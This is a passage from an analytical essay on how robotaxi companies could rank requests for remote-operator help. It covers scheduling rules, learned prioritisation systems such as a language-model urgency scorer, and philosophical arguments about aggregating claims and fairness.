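A company can't know in advance how long a request will take. A passenger who feels ill may need one minute of reassurance or ten minutes on the phone with a doctor. If such calls take two minutes on average, D's ratio falls to 4 and the fire engine goes first. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, a research project at Georgia Tech, found that the rule remains nearly optimal when handling times are uncertain and several servers share the work. A company can also learn the averages from experience. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) studies a single server that starts without knowing the handling times and estimates them as it works. Its total loss, compared with a server that knows them from the start, stops growing with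 time.

The weights are harder to obtain, because records of past requests don't contain them. If C has a weight of 20 and D a weight of 8, a one-minute delay to the fire engine counts as much as a two-and-a-half-minute delay to the ill passenger. Raising the engine's weight to 33 would put it first, and instead raising the stranded passenger's weight from 6 to 11 would put B ahead of the engine. The arithmetic is correct in each case, so whoever sets the weights is making a moral judgement.

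Adding up the weights is itself such a judgement. Suppose a one-minute answer would free six empty cars in a side street. Their combined weight is 6 and so is their ratio, which puts them ahead of the fire engine. A company that finds this absurd can put emergencies in a class of their own and use the ratio only within each class. Scheduling theory does not address the ethical question of whether either choice is fair to the people who wait.

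### Deadlines

Using weights means assuming that every minute of delay does the same harm, but some harms happen all at once. If the fire engine must pass within four minutes, Smith's rule fails, because its order clears the way at minute five. Only serving C first meets the deadline. The best order that starts with C is C, D, B, A, which raises the sum by 12 to 170 and means the ill passenger's request is resolved at minute five instead of minute one. If the engine had five minutes, the order from Smith's rule would meet the deadline. Setting the deadline therefore requires judgement, just as setting the weights does, and often a guess about how fast a fire is spreading.

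When several requests have deadlines, the obvious rule is to serve the one due earliest first. Karger and colleagues prove that this minimises the longest overrun past any deadline. But when there isn't enough time to meet every deadline, the rule can miss more of them than necessary. For example, four requests of two minutes each, due at minutes 1, 3, 5 and 7, would finish at minutes 2, 4, 6 and 8, each a minute late. The operator can't meet the first deadline in any order. Moving that request to the end gets the other three done on time, but makes it seven minutes late.

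If a late answer is still useful, answering all four cars a minute late may be acceptable. If each car must be moved before a train arrives, the operator should give up on moving the one that can't be moved in time, get its passengers out another way and save the other three. *An Economic Evaluation of Job Shop Dispatching Rules* describes a similar choice in factories. Doing short jobs first keeps the machines busy, while doing the job with the least time to spare keeps more promises to customers, and the better rule depends on how much idle machines and broken promises cost.

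For many requests, the cost of waiting rises faster as time passes, which falls between a steady cost and a hard deadline. A passenger in a stopped car may be fine for five minutes, anxious after 15 and in trouble after an hour in the heat. The generalised c-mu rule accounts for this by multiplying μ by the cost of waiting at that moment. Li and colleagues point out a flaw in the rule, which is that if waiting costs nothing until a deadline and a great deal afterwards, a request gets priority only once the deadline has passed.

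Their remedy is to use the expected cost a little later instead of the cost now. They look ahead by a random amount of time, whose average is:

1 ÷ (requests of this kind the operator can finish per minute − requests of this kind that arrive per minute)

The more of the operator's time requests with deadlines take up, the earlier the rule moves them to the front. Suppose requests take a minute on average, and one kind has a weight of 0 before its deadline and 10 afterwards, while the rest have a constant weight of 5. If one deadline request arrives every two minutes, each moves to the front about 1.4 minutes before its deadline. If four arrive every five minutes, each moves about 3.5 minutes before.

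In simulations, this rule cost less than all the existing rules tested. But the formula works only if such requests arrive more slowly than the operator can finish them, which may not be true in a blackout.

### Cars that block each other

Lenstra and Shmoys list the usual assumptions of the simplest scheduling problems. All jobs are there from the start, their lengths are known and don't depend on the order, none has a deadline, none has to wait for another, and nobody interrupts a job once it has begun. In a control room, each of these assumptions sometimes fails. For example, whenever robotaxis stand in a line, some jobs have to wait for others.

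Suppose A, the empty car, is blocking D, the car with the ill passenger, so the operator has to free A before D. Together they have a weight of 9 and take two minutes, a ratio of 4.5, which puts the pair between C and B. The best order becomes C, A, D, B, at 181. The empty car moves from last place to second because it is blocking D. Ranking each request separately would leave it until last.

No fast method is known for finding the best order for a large number of jobs that must wait for one another in complicated ways. Goemans and Williamson (2000), in *Two-Dimensional Gantt Charts*, describe the general problem as NP-complete, the term for a large group of such problems, but also describe special cases that a computer can solve quickly, including those built up from simple chains. A line of cars is a chain, and a small jam has few enough possible orders for a computer to try them all, so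 computing the best order is unlikely to be the obstacle.

Real gridlock can include cars that block each other in a circle, which this theory doesn't cover. If car A blocks B, B blocks C and C blocks A, none of them can go first. An operator has to move one of them part of the way, or several at once. The software also has to identify which cars are blocking which.

### Interrupting a request under way

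New requests arrive while operators are busy, so the rule must also cover when an operator should drop one task for another. Suppose the operator has spent one minute clearing the fire engine's path (C), with three minutes to go, when the ill passenger's request (D) comes in. If the operator finishes C first, the remaining weighted waiting time is 20 × 3 + 8 × 4 = 92. If the operator switches to D for a minute and then returns to C, the total is 8 × 1 + 20 × 4 = 88, so switching is slightly better.

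This leaves out the time an operator needs to take in the first scene again. If that takes more than 12 seconds, switching no longer has an advantage, and if it takes 30 seconds, the figure for switching is 98. After two minutes of work on C, the operator should stay with it even if switching takes no time, because the remaining two minutes give C a ratio of 10.

Karger and colleagues show that if the operator can switch between requests without losing time and all requests matter equally, always working on the request that needs the least additional time gives the lowest average finishing time. If some requests matter more than others, no fast method is known for finding the best order, even when switching takes no time. If the operator can't interrupt a request once it is started, they may have to decide whether to start on a minor request or stay free in case a serious one arrives.

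A sensible rule for a control room would let a new request interrupt the operator only when it is much more urgent than the current one. The rule matters less when the current request is a question that takes ten seconds, since the operator might as well finish it.

### Requests that never reach the front

A strict ranking can leave a low-priority request waiting indefinitely because more important requests keep arriving, a problem computer scientists call starvation. In the example, the empty car in the side street waits eight minutes, but if a new request with a higher ratio arrived every minute, the operator would never get to it.

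It may be right to let an empty car wait, but a very long wait is a reason to reassess its request. The software assigned the low rank using the information available at the time, and the car may since have started to block a driveway or an ambulance.

One common remedy is to let priority rise with waiting time. If A gains half a point of weight for every minute it waits, it overtakes a newly arrived B after four minutes, a new C after eight and a new D after 14. This guarantees that A's turn comes eventually, but an empty car that has waited long enough would come before a passenger who has just fallen ill. A company can avoid this by letting requests rise only within their class, or by setting a maximum wait after which someone has to check the car, without necessarily freeing it. Reserving one operator for old requests would also work, but it would slow answers to urgent ones.

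If requests gain priority as they wait, a faster increase shortens the wait for routine requests but makes them more likely to go ahead of urgent ones. Choosing the rate is therefore another judgement about whose time matters.

### Learning the order from people

Researchers have also tried to avoid setting weights by hand. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, built software that learns from an operator's choices. The operator first manages four robots, few enough to monitor, while the software records which one they control and when. The software then picks the robot that the operator would most likely have chosen from a group of 12.

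The method gives each robot a score based on its current state, and assumes that the chance of choosing robot i is:

e^(score of i) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all robots

With three robots scored 2, 1 and 0, the person would choose the first about 67% of the time, the second 24% and the third 9%. The software uses a small neural network to adjust the scoring until it best fits the recorded choices.

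A robot that the person left alone may still have needed help, because it may have been second in line behind one in worse trouble. Comparing the robots with each other allows for this, whereas a simpler program would treat every robot left alone as one that needed no help. In a simulation with an artificial operator, where the researchers knew the correct choice, the comparative method picked the right robot 79% of the time and the simpler program 32%. Any company that trained software on its own control room's records would have to avoid the simpler program's mistake, since a car that waited in a blackout may well have needed help.

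The researchers then tested the system on 12 people with an average age of 21. Their robots had to cross three rooms in a video game, avoid hazards and collect health packs. Participants scored significantly better and found the task easier when the software switched them from robot to robot than when they chose for themselves. In a small demonstration with up to three real robots driving laps, one of the researchers also did better with the software's help.

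The test showed better performance, measured in game points, but did not measure harm to people. The learned scores also differed between participants. One person's software sent them mostly to robots near the goal, another's to robots near health packs. In a game this is a matter of style, but in a control room a passenger's place in the queue would depend on whose habits the software had copied. The software would still use weights, but they would be inside a neural network, where they are harder to read.

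### Ranking robots by trouble, uncertainty and risk

In interactive fleet learning, a group of robots shares one control program, which improves whenever a person steps in to help. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, asked how to divide a few people among many such robots. Their own rule ranks robots in three steps:

1. Robots that are stuck and need a person to reset them.
2. Robots whose program is uncertain what to do next.
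3. Robots that are likely to get stuck soon.

A person who has started helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. A robot with a priority of zero gets no help even if someone is free.

The main test used 100 simulated robots and ten simulated helpers. The robots had to walk on two legs, walk on four legs or turn a cube in an artificial hand. The researchers measured completed tasks, resets, idle time and the fleet's success per unit of human effort. Their rule achieved up to 8.8 times as much success per unit of effort as the alternatives. On the cube task, however, robots needed more resets than under some other rules. The researchers suspect that the task was too hard for the robots, so restarting them only gave them another chance to drop the cube.

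They also tried the rule on four real robot arms that pushed a small cube around, with two human helpers, where its advantage was small. One reason they suggest is that uncertainty is a poor sign of need. If two actions are equally good, the program's uncertainty may be high even though either action would do. A driverless car that can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right could request help for the same reason.

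These are measures of efficiency. The closest thing to an accident in the experiment was a robot falling, and the robots carried no passengers. At the start of each run, the rule gives stuck robots no priority and leaves them idle, because helping robots that still move produces better training data. That makes sense in a laboratory, but on a road it would mean leaving passengers stranded in order to improve the software.

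### FleetAgent

The most recent of these systems, described in *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), was designed for driverless cars. It is meant to identify the cars that are likely to need an operator, without waiting for them to ask. Each car sends a message listing the lanes and road edges around it, the position, heading and likely movement of nearby objects, and its own planned path. The message is about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for the camera images.

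A language model in the cloud reads the message and briefly summarizes the scene and the plan, so that an operator who switches to the car can catch up quickly. It also scores the plan's urgency from 0 to 10, where 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is immediate danger.

To train and test the model, the researchers took real drives from a public dataset and replaced some of the human drivers' paths with unsuitable ones, such as accelerating where the driver had kept a steady speed. Another AI model drafted the scores and people corrected them. A tested model failed a case if its score was below the corrected score or more than two points above it. FleetAgent failed 12.1% of the 1,982 test cases, while the general-purpose models it was compared with failed 13.6% to 16.1%.

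This lead is modest, and Peng and colleagues say the comparison wasn't controlled, because the models had been prepared differently for the task. The test may also have been fairly easy. About 85% of the test cases were paths that human drivers had taken. If nearly all of those deserved a score of 2 or less, a program that gave every car a 2 would fail on only about 15% of the cases.

The researchers had no access to a working control room, so they tested the scores only on recorded scenes. They measured errors in the scores, not whether an operator helped the right car sooner or whether anyone avoided injury. They plan tests with operators.

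The model took 4.4 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow to prevent most imminent crashes but hardly matters for a car that has stopped. A more serious limit is that the message describes the road and the traffic but not the people in the car, so FleetAgent could not detect that the passenger in D feels ill.

### Inflated urgency

Peng and colleagues tolerate scores that are slightly too high because they consider missed emergencies worse than false alarms, which mainly add to operators' workload. That is reasonable for a single car, but in a queue a false alarm also delays help for other cars. Suppose one car correctly gets a 7, while another gets an 8 but deserves a 6. Neither score counts as a failure in their test, but the operator helps the wrong car first.

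If urgent requests get faster answers, an engineer who wants a new type of car to perform well has a reason to set its threshold for "urgent" low. Even without that motive, excessive caution can make requests seem more urgent than they are, and so can a passenger who falsely claims to be ill to get the car moving.

Labeling routine requests as urgent hurts the people the urgent class was meant to protect. If an operator receives five urgent and four routine requests every ten minutes, relabeling three of the routine ones as urgent raises the average wait for the urgent class from 1.8 minutes to 4.5. The average wait for the remaining routine request rises from 18 minutes to 45. If all nine are labeled urgent, the operator handles them in order of arrival, and the average wait is nine minutes.

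A company can limit inflated urgency ratings by basing the highest class on information from outside the car, such as a call from a fire dispatcher, or by having a person confirm each emergency within a few seconds. It could also cap the share of requests rated urgent, but it would have to lift the cap in a real disaster, when most requests may be urgent.

### What the companies have said

No robotaxi company appears to have published a rule for which request goes first when all its operators are busy. Companies' public statements deal mostly with who handles a request.

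Waymo passes its more complex tasks to the Event Response Team, whose members need a special certification. Axios describes them as the company's most experienced remote staff. In effect, certain kinds of event have a separate queue, so a police officer's call doesn't compete with hundreds of questions about traffic cones. This separation doesn't set the order within either queue. Tesla has not explained how its software chooses which car to connect to a free operator. Zoox's measures for busy periods affect the length of the queue but not its order.

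Waymo's filing on the San Francisco blackout does not give the order in which operators handled the backlog, and the company has not released any classes, weights or deadlines for its planned "triage-type" system. Smith, the legal scholar, lists reassigning requests among the tasks that the industry handles poorly. Companies have disclosed equally little about when an operator may leave one car to help another.

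Companies have some reasons to keep their rules private. Passengers who knew the rules could claim whatever symptom gets the fastest answer, and a list of weights would look bad in court. But a company could publish its classes of request and their order without revealing how its software detects an emergency.

The blackout also suggests that a good rule is not enough without the right information. A fire dispatcher who spent ten minutes on hold that evening knew that a Waymo car was blocking a fire crew. The car may only have sent a request to confirm that it could cross at a dark traffic light, like hundreds of others. Unless someone linked the call to that request, even a rule that put fire engines first would have ranked it as routine.

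## What could justify helping one vehicle before another

If a company treats a delay to a fire engine as more important than a delay to a stranded passenger, it needs a reason, ideally one the passenger could accept. Philosophers and doctors have long argued over who should get a scarce drug, a seat in a lifeboat or a hospital bed. Their arguments apply fairly well to remote operation, because it also involves choosing between people who need help. The main difference is that people waiting for a remote operator usually lose minutes rather than their lives, so the choice is often between preventing many small losses and preventing one large one.

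### Helping the larger number

Suppose two robotaxis have stopped in fast lanes a mile apart. One carries four passengers and the other carries one, everyone faces the same risk, and only one operator is free. The argument for helping the four first has three premises:

1. Each person's safety counts equally.
2. It is worse if more people come to harm.
3. Someone who can prevent only one of two bad outcomes should prevent the worse one.

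In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) denies that it is worse if more people come to harm. He discusses Foot's case of a scarce drug, where one patient needs the whole dose and the same dose could save five others. Either outcome is worse for those who die, but Taurek finds nobody for whom five deaths are worse than one, because none of the five loses more when the other four die too. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five rather than one, since the five together are worth more to him. But he cares about people because of what each of them stands to lose. If all six people in the drug case were strangers, he would flip a coin to give everyone an equal chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

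Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, he could take it without wronging the other five. Taurek infers that anyone else who owned the drug and had no special obligations could give it to David.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David is merely permitted to save himself, and that this permission doesn't extend to someone who loses nothing either way, such as a remote operator. Parfit also thinks harms to different people can be added up. Fifty headaches are worse than one for a single person, and fifty people with one headache each suffer about as much in total as one person with all fifty, even though nobody feels the total. He thinks people save the larger number because they give equal weight to saving each person.

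Frances Kamm and Thomas Scanlon try to reach the same conclusion without adding up harms. *Aggregation and two moral methods* (Kamm, 2005) discusses the argument's two steps, balancing and tie-breaking. If each taxi has one passenger, the passengers' claims balance. If one taxi has a second passenger and the operator still treats the choice as a tie, the second passenger can complain that the operator would have done the same without her. For her claim to count, it must break the tie in favor of her taxi.

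Tyler Doggett argues in *What is Wrong with Kamm's and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* that saving the smaller group is fair by Kamm's and Scanlon's own standards. In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz (2024) thinks neither side can win by appealing to equality. He compares saving the larger number to majority rule, where everyone has one vote, and Taurek's view to a unanimity rule, where everyone has a veto. Both rules treat people as equals, but under a unanimity rule an extra vote doesn't break a tie. Kamm and Scanlon therefore need the further premise that any person's claim can break a tie. That premise is plausible in a control room, because a passenger whose presence never affects who gets help has a reasonable complaint, even if it isn't about equality.

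This dispute matters less for remote operation than it seems to, because Taurek accepts that a shared service may prioritize the larger group. He imagines a Coast Guard captain who can sail first to a crowd at the north end of a volcanic island or to a handful of people in the south. If the islanders bought the ship together and agreed in advance to save the larger group, the captain should go north. None of them knew where they would be when the volcano erupted, so the policy gave each of them the best chance. If one of six people ends up alone by chance, saving the larger group gives each person a five-in-six chance of rescue, compared with one in two for a coin toss.

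The argument fails if the same few people always live in the south. Taurek thinks they could hold out for a fairer policy, a lower price or some other compensation. Parfit would have the majority pay the minority's share. Robotaxi users could face the same problem if people in one suburb usually ride alone while shuttles in the centre are full. Helping the vehicle with the most passengers first would then leave the suburb waiting in every emergency. A lower fare does little for someone stuck in a fast lane, so the company would do better to guarantee the suburb a maximum wait.

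Lawlor takes a middle position in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*. If one group has 1,000,000 people and the other 1,000,001, he thinks giving everyone an equal chance may be worth more than saving one extra person. A taxi seldom carries more than four people, so a difference of one is rarely such a small proportion of the group. But if the operator is only guessing how many people are in each car, they have little reason to base the decision on a difference of one.

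### Helping whoever is in most danger

On one view, the operator should answer the strongest claim to help, and a claim is stronger the more a person stands to lose and the sooner they will lose it. Counting people therefore doesn't settle much when the dangers differ. A passenger who can't breathe should come before four who are late for dinner.

Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, gives a reason for ranking physical danger above inconvenience. He thinks avoiding serious injury has priority over providing benefits, in law as well as in ordinary moral thinking, because such injury interferes with nearly everything else a person might want to do.

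One objection to helping the person in most danger first is that the operator may be able to do little for them. In medicine, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) criticised treating the sickest first because it ignores how well patients are likely to do after treatment. Suppose a passenger on a bridge has a 2% chance of serious injury in the next ten minutes, and the operator can reduce it only to 1.8% because the car barely moves. A passenger in a tunnel has a 1% chance, which the operator can reduce to 0.1%. The passenger on the bridge is in more danger, but helping the one in the tunnel removes four and a half times as much risk.

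It is therefore better to measure urgency by the harm a remote operator would prevent by answering. The passenger on the bridge still needs help, but from police officers who can close the lane.

A rule that sends help where it achieves most also makes people wait longer if they are harder to help. A passenger in a wheelchair may need more time to leave a car, and a deaf passenger may need more time to explain what is wrong. Smith's rule, which ranks cases by the harm of waiting divided by the handling time, would move both back in the queue even if they were in as much danger as anyone else. The company can prevent this by using the average handling time for each type of emergency instead of an estimate for each passenger. This is worth doing even though it makes the queue slightly less efficient.

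How long someone has waited may also matter. Parfit argues that past suffering counts when deciding who is worst off, and that people who have suffered more have a stronger claim to be spared further pain. On this view, the passenger who was stuck for nearly two hours on Wuhan's ring road had a stronger claim to help than someone in equal danger who had been stuck for ten minutes. This is a moral reason to raise priority with waiting time, in addition to the practical reason of making sure every request gets answered. It applies best when people are in similar danger, because an operator can still prevent an injury but can't undo a long wait.

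### Order of arrival and drawing lots

Taking requests in order of arrival doesn't require anyone to judge whose problem matters more. If people have similar claims, they deserve equal treatment, and a queue that nobody may jump seems to provide it. Such a queue is also easy to check and hard to corrupt.

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel object that in medicine, first-come, first-served favours the lucky and the well-off, who hear about treatments sooner, travel faster and can more easily wait in line. Robotaxi passengers don't have to travel to the queue, but a car still gets an earlier place if it has a good mobile connection or software that asks for help sooner. People outside the vehicles do worst because they can't send an assistance request. If a stopped taxi blocks an ambulance, the patient's place in the queue depends on when the car asks for help or when someone gets through to the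 company.

This unfairness is tolerable when little is at stake. If two passengers at the kerb both want to get home, one may wait two minutes longer because their request happened to arrive a few seconds later, and next time the other may be the one who waits. Arrival order is therefore a reasonable way to rank routine requests, but a poor reason to make someone in danger wait.

Drawing lots removes the advantage of asking early but makes waiting times less even. Suppose ten cars are waiting, a new one joins whenever the operator frees one, and the software picks the next car at random. A car then has a 12% chance of still waiting after the operator has helped 20 others. If the operator helped cars in order of arrival, it would be among the next ten helped. More fundamentally, Parfit objects that being in the smaller group is bad luck, and a coin toss only transfers that bad luck to other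 people.

Drawing lots makes most sense when two people in grave danger have equal claims. Kamm imagines a choice between saving one person's life and saving another's while also curing a third person's sore throat. Many people think the sore throat should not decide who lives. In *How to Count Sore Throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé explain this by fairness. A coin toss would give each of the two people a 50% chance of living, and no number of sore throats is important enough to take that chance away. In Kamm's view, a more serious claim, such as the threat of paralysis in one leg, can break the tie.

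The control room's software should therefore draw lots between two equally ill passengers, even if one passenger's taxi is also delaying a delivery van. But it should put that taxi first if freeing it would let a doctor reach a badly injured cyclist. The passenger who loses the draw usually waits a few minutes longer, which makes a lottery easier to accept than in Kamm's example but also makes the right to an equal chance less valuable.

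### Short delays for many against one patient

In philosophy, aggregation means adding up different people's gains or losses. Suppose one robotaxi is blocking an ambulance with a patient inside, another is blocking trams and buses with 500 passengers, and a remote operator needs three minutes to move either robotaxi. Freeing the ambulance first delays the passengers by three minutes each, or 25 hours in total, while freeing the trams and buses first delays the patient by three minutes.

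A rule that adds up weighted minutes will favour the passengers over the patient if the traffic jam is big enough, however much weight the company gives the patient's minutes. If a minute counts 400 times as much for the patient as for a passenger, 500 passengers are enough to outweigh the patient. If it counts 1,000 times as much, it takes 1,001.

*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes Scanlon's well-known case against this kind of adding up. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Freeing him requires switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks rescuers should free Jones immediately, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint as serious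 as his. Bertram doubts, apparently half in jest, that most people would agree.

The patient in the ambulance has an even stronger claim than Jones if their condition could get worse. None of the 500 passengers could reasonably ask the patient to wait so that they could arrive three minutes earlier, and on Scanlon's view the number of passengers makes no difference.

One can accept this and still let numbers count. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends Aggregate Relevant Claims, a principle under which claims may be added up only if they are comparable to the strongest competing claim. It supports saving many people from being permanently bedridden over saving one person from death, but it doesn't support letting one person die to spare others a very minor harm, however many they are. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one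 can sympathize*, proposes a test under which a claim counts if one could sympathise with the person for wanting to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. By this test, the claim of a passenger close to heatstroke might count against the patient's, but the claim of a passenger who would miss a tram does not.

The table shows what different views imply if the alternative is to help one gravely ill patient first.

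| Competing group | Add up every loss | Add up only comparable claims | Compare individuals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 passengers, each three minutes late | The group, if it is large enough | The patient | The patient |
| 30 people close to heatstroke in a bus | Probably the group | The group, if heatstroke is serious enough to compare | The patient |
| Two equally ill patients in another ambulance | The two patients | The two patients | A tie |

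Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that enough small harms can outweigh a death. One death would be better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. Many people would accept that risk to avoid a day-long headache, so five million headaches seem worse than five million such risks, and therefore worse than one death.

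Norcross's argument puts real pressure on Scanlon's view, but people who risk their lives to avoid a headache get the benefit themselves. The patient gets nothing in return when the passengers arrive on time. His argument is more persuasive when the delay itself is dangerous. Suppose the 500 passengers were stuck in live traffic lanes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of death per minute. Three minutes would cause 0.0015 expected deaths. If the same delay raised the patient's chance of dying by one percentage point, or 0.01 expected deaths, the patient would still come first. It would take more than 3,300 passengers to change that. (The risks are invented.)

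Counting only comparable claims can also give strange results when people are added to both groups. Bourguignon and Mossé discuss a choice between saving one person from death and curing 1,001 people of a mild illness. Some theories favour the dying person but switch to the larger group if ten severely ill people join each side, which is odd because the additions are identical. Bourguignon and Mossé show that anyone who rejects sore throats as tie-breakers, and accepts their explanation from fairness, must also reject this switch. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* defends limited aggregation against a related objection by Joe Horton, who thinks that combining groups exposes a fatal flaw in it.

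Voorhoeve's principle gives a moral reason for treating emergencies as a separate class, so that six empty cars together can't outrank a fire engine. Within that class, the company can count people and compare dangers. This priority shouldn't extend to every precaution, because a company would then have to keep adding operators as long as another one could reduce anyone's risk of death even slightly, however much this raised fares. Giving way to an ambulance that is already waiting, by contrast, delays each passenger by only a few minutes.

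### Passengers and people outside the vehicle

A company has some reason to favour its own passengers. They paid for a ride, and the company promised them help if something went wrong. Even Taurek, who denies any general duty to save the larger number of people, accepts that a contract can create a special obligation to one person. Passengers also depend on the company more than most people do, since nobody in the car can drive it away.

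People outside the vehicle can reply that they agreed to nothing and gain nothing from the ride. If a robotaxi is in their way, they can also ask the company to stop obstructing them, as a patient in a blocked ambulance would, whereas a passenger who falls ill is asking the company for help. Under Foot's distinction between aiding people and not injuring them, the patient's claim is, if anything, stricter than the passenger's.

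Passengers do not deserve less protection just because they accepted some risk. Someone who orders a taxi accepts the normal risks of traffic, but not being stranded in a fast lane for two hours because the company has too few operators. A child in the car may not have accepted any risk.

The company should therefore rank passengers and people outside its vehicles together, by how much danger each is in. Its contract entitles passengers to services such as a refund, a replacement ride or someone to talk to on the phone, and perhaps to slight priority when the competing requests are all routine. The contract can't justify putting a passenger's convenience above an outsider's safety. Taurek allows someone who owns a drug to give it to a friend, but he says a Coast Guard captain may not rescue the captain's own friends first. A company with thousands of vehicles on public streets is more like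 the captain.

Paying extra for faster help is harder to rule out completely. Many businesses sell quicker service, and if a premium customer gets an answer a minute sooner about a closed lane, nobody is in danger. But other passengers in the queue then wait longer, as do people stuck behind their cars, who were never offered the premium service. The company could avoid this by using the premium fees to hire extra operators. In an emergency, payment shouldn't count. Taurek says a policy that saves researchers, managers and people with high IQs first doesn't show equal concern for everyone, and the same is true of a policy that saves premium customers first.

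Profit can also affect the order without anyone deciding that it should. If a request's priority depends partly on lost fares, a stopped car in a busy business district will outrank one in a poor suburb, even if both are blocking a bus. Lost fares are a fair way to choose between empty cars that are in nobody's way. Once a car holds people up or puts them in danger, the district it is in should not affect its priority.

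### Rules from Germany and the European Union

Official ethics guidelines cover some of these questions, although their authors were thinking mainly of crashes. Germany's transport minister appointed the commission behind the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Its rules for unavoidable accidents include:

- Software may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
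- It may not offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- Those who take part in creating the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The commission also put protecting human life first and ranked property damage below personal injury, according to a summary by the research centre iMOVE Australia.

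The ban on personal features fits a priority rule well if it means that these features can't change how much a person's life counts. It shouldn't prevent operators from responding to what a person needs. In a hot car, an 80-year-old may be in more danger than a 30-year-old, so the operator may have good reason to help the older passenger first. That reason is the danger from the heat, and it applies equally to a 30-year-old with a heart condition.

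The German ethics commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another doesn't stop a remote operator from helping four passengers before a fifth, because the operator is choosing whom to help first rather than whom to harm. The commission makes an exception for general programming that reduces the number of injuries. This exception resembles the islanders' agreement in Taurek's "Should the Numbers Count?" to rescue the larger group, since both policies can be set before anyone knows who will be hurt.

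The rule about people who are not involved is hard to apply, even in a crash. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, ask whether a pedestrian on the pavement is involved, or becomes involved only when the car decides to swerve. In a traffic jam, a driver behind a stopped robotaxi is part of the traffic but has no control over the robotaxi. The rule suggests that a company shouldn't protect its passengers by moving the danger to someone on the pavement, but it doesn't settle who should get help first.

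In June 2020, a European Commission group of 14 experts, including philosophers, lawyers and transport engineers, published 20 recommendations on the ethics of automated vehicles. Santoni de Sio (2021), the group's rapporteur, describes them in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*. The group recommended that automated vehicles help correct inequalities between road users, for example by behaving differently around pedestrians and cyclists. Santoni de Sio explains that the aim is to give vulnerable people the same level of safety as everyone else, not a higher one. The group also warned against discrimination in who gets which service. That warning would count against favouring profitable districts in an emergency.

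The group considered a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash acceptable if it results from continuously distributing risk in ways that improve safety and equality between categories of road users. It did not rank victims. A company can apply this to its queue by reviewing the results over many months. If stopped robotaxis repeatedly force cyclists into fast traffic while operators attend to passengers first, cyclists are bearing too much of the risk, even if each decision looked reasonable. The company should then give more weight to cars that block cycle lanes.

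### What surveys can show

The best-known survey on driverless cars is the Moral Machine experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Robinson and colleagues, people from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million choices in an online game. Each time, a car was about to crash and the player had to choose between two outcomes. The outcomes differed in whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, how many there were, and features such as age, sex, fitness and social status.

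Players differed widely, and Robinson and colleagues see no overwhelming consensus. They also argue that current ethical guidelines contradict public opinion. In their view, studies of this kind often lack real-world validity because players face no consequences and may not feel much involved in the choice, so they recommend using virtual reality or driving simulators.

Experts disagree as well. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 people who work on automated vehicles, 33 of whom had direct experience developing them. Participants considered two cases. In one, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of a car, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve and kill a pedestrian on the pavement. The interviewers then changed details, such as the number of people or their ages,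 to see whether participants would change their minds.

Seventeen experts cited the number of lives, ten cited obeying the rules of the road, and ten cited who was responsible for the risk. Eight refused to have the car swerve onto the pavement whatever the details, reasoning that the occupant had accepted the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not. Five took people's character into account. Thirteen kept their opinion in both cases, eight changed it in both, and six avoided the questions. One expert leaned towards saving a school bus full of children partly because it would be better for the company's public relations, but found even that choice hard.

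These numbers show which reasons came up, but they don't measure how common each opinion is among experts in general. The researchers recruited some participants through others, and most of the participants worked in Western countries.

Neither study covered who should wait for help, which people might judge differently from who should die in a crash. Researchers could ask people directly, for example by having them rank a blocked ambulance, a frightened passenger and a full tram. The results would help a company predict which rule people would accept and notice a reason for priority it had missed, but they couldn't show that the rule was right. If most respondents wanted to help young passengers before old ones in equal danger, older passengers would still have good grounds to object.

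### A fair procedure

None of these grounds produces a complete ranking, and reasonable people will disagree about the details, such as how many minutes on hold a passenger's panic is worth. Norman Daniels and James Sabin faced a similar problem in health care, where insurers and public health systems have to refuse some treatments. Their answer, called accountability for reasonableness, is to judge the way an organisation makes such decisions. It sets four conditions:

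1. The decisions and the reasons for them are public.
2. The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
3. People can challenge a decision, and the organisation can revise it in light of new evidence.
4. Someone makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

For a robotaxi company, this would mean publishing its classes of request and explaining why each is ranked where it is. A delayed passenger can accept that blocked emergency vehicles come first because someone may die, but not that business districts come first because the company earns more there. The company should discuss the rule with passengers, people with disabilities, emergency services and residents before it is needed. Most people don't know at that point whether they will be in the taxi, the ambulance or the tram, so they have reason to want a rule that works for all three. People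 in outlying districts may already know that the rule will work against them, so they need to be consulted separately. The company should also change the rule after incidents in which it works badly.

A fair procedure doesn't guarantee a good rule. People may agree that reasons should be relevant and still disagree about whether a premium fare is relevant. A company could also consult people and then ignore what they say. But if it publishes its reasons, outsiders can see which claims it has left out.

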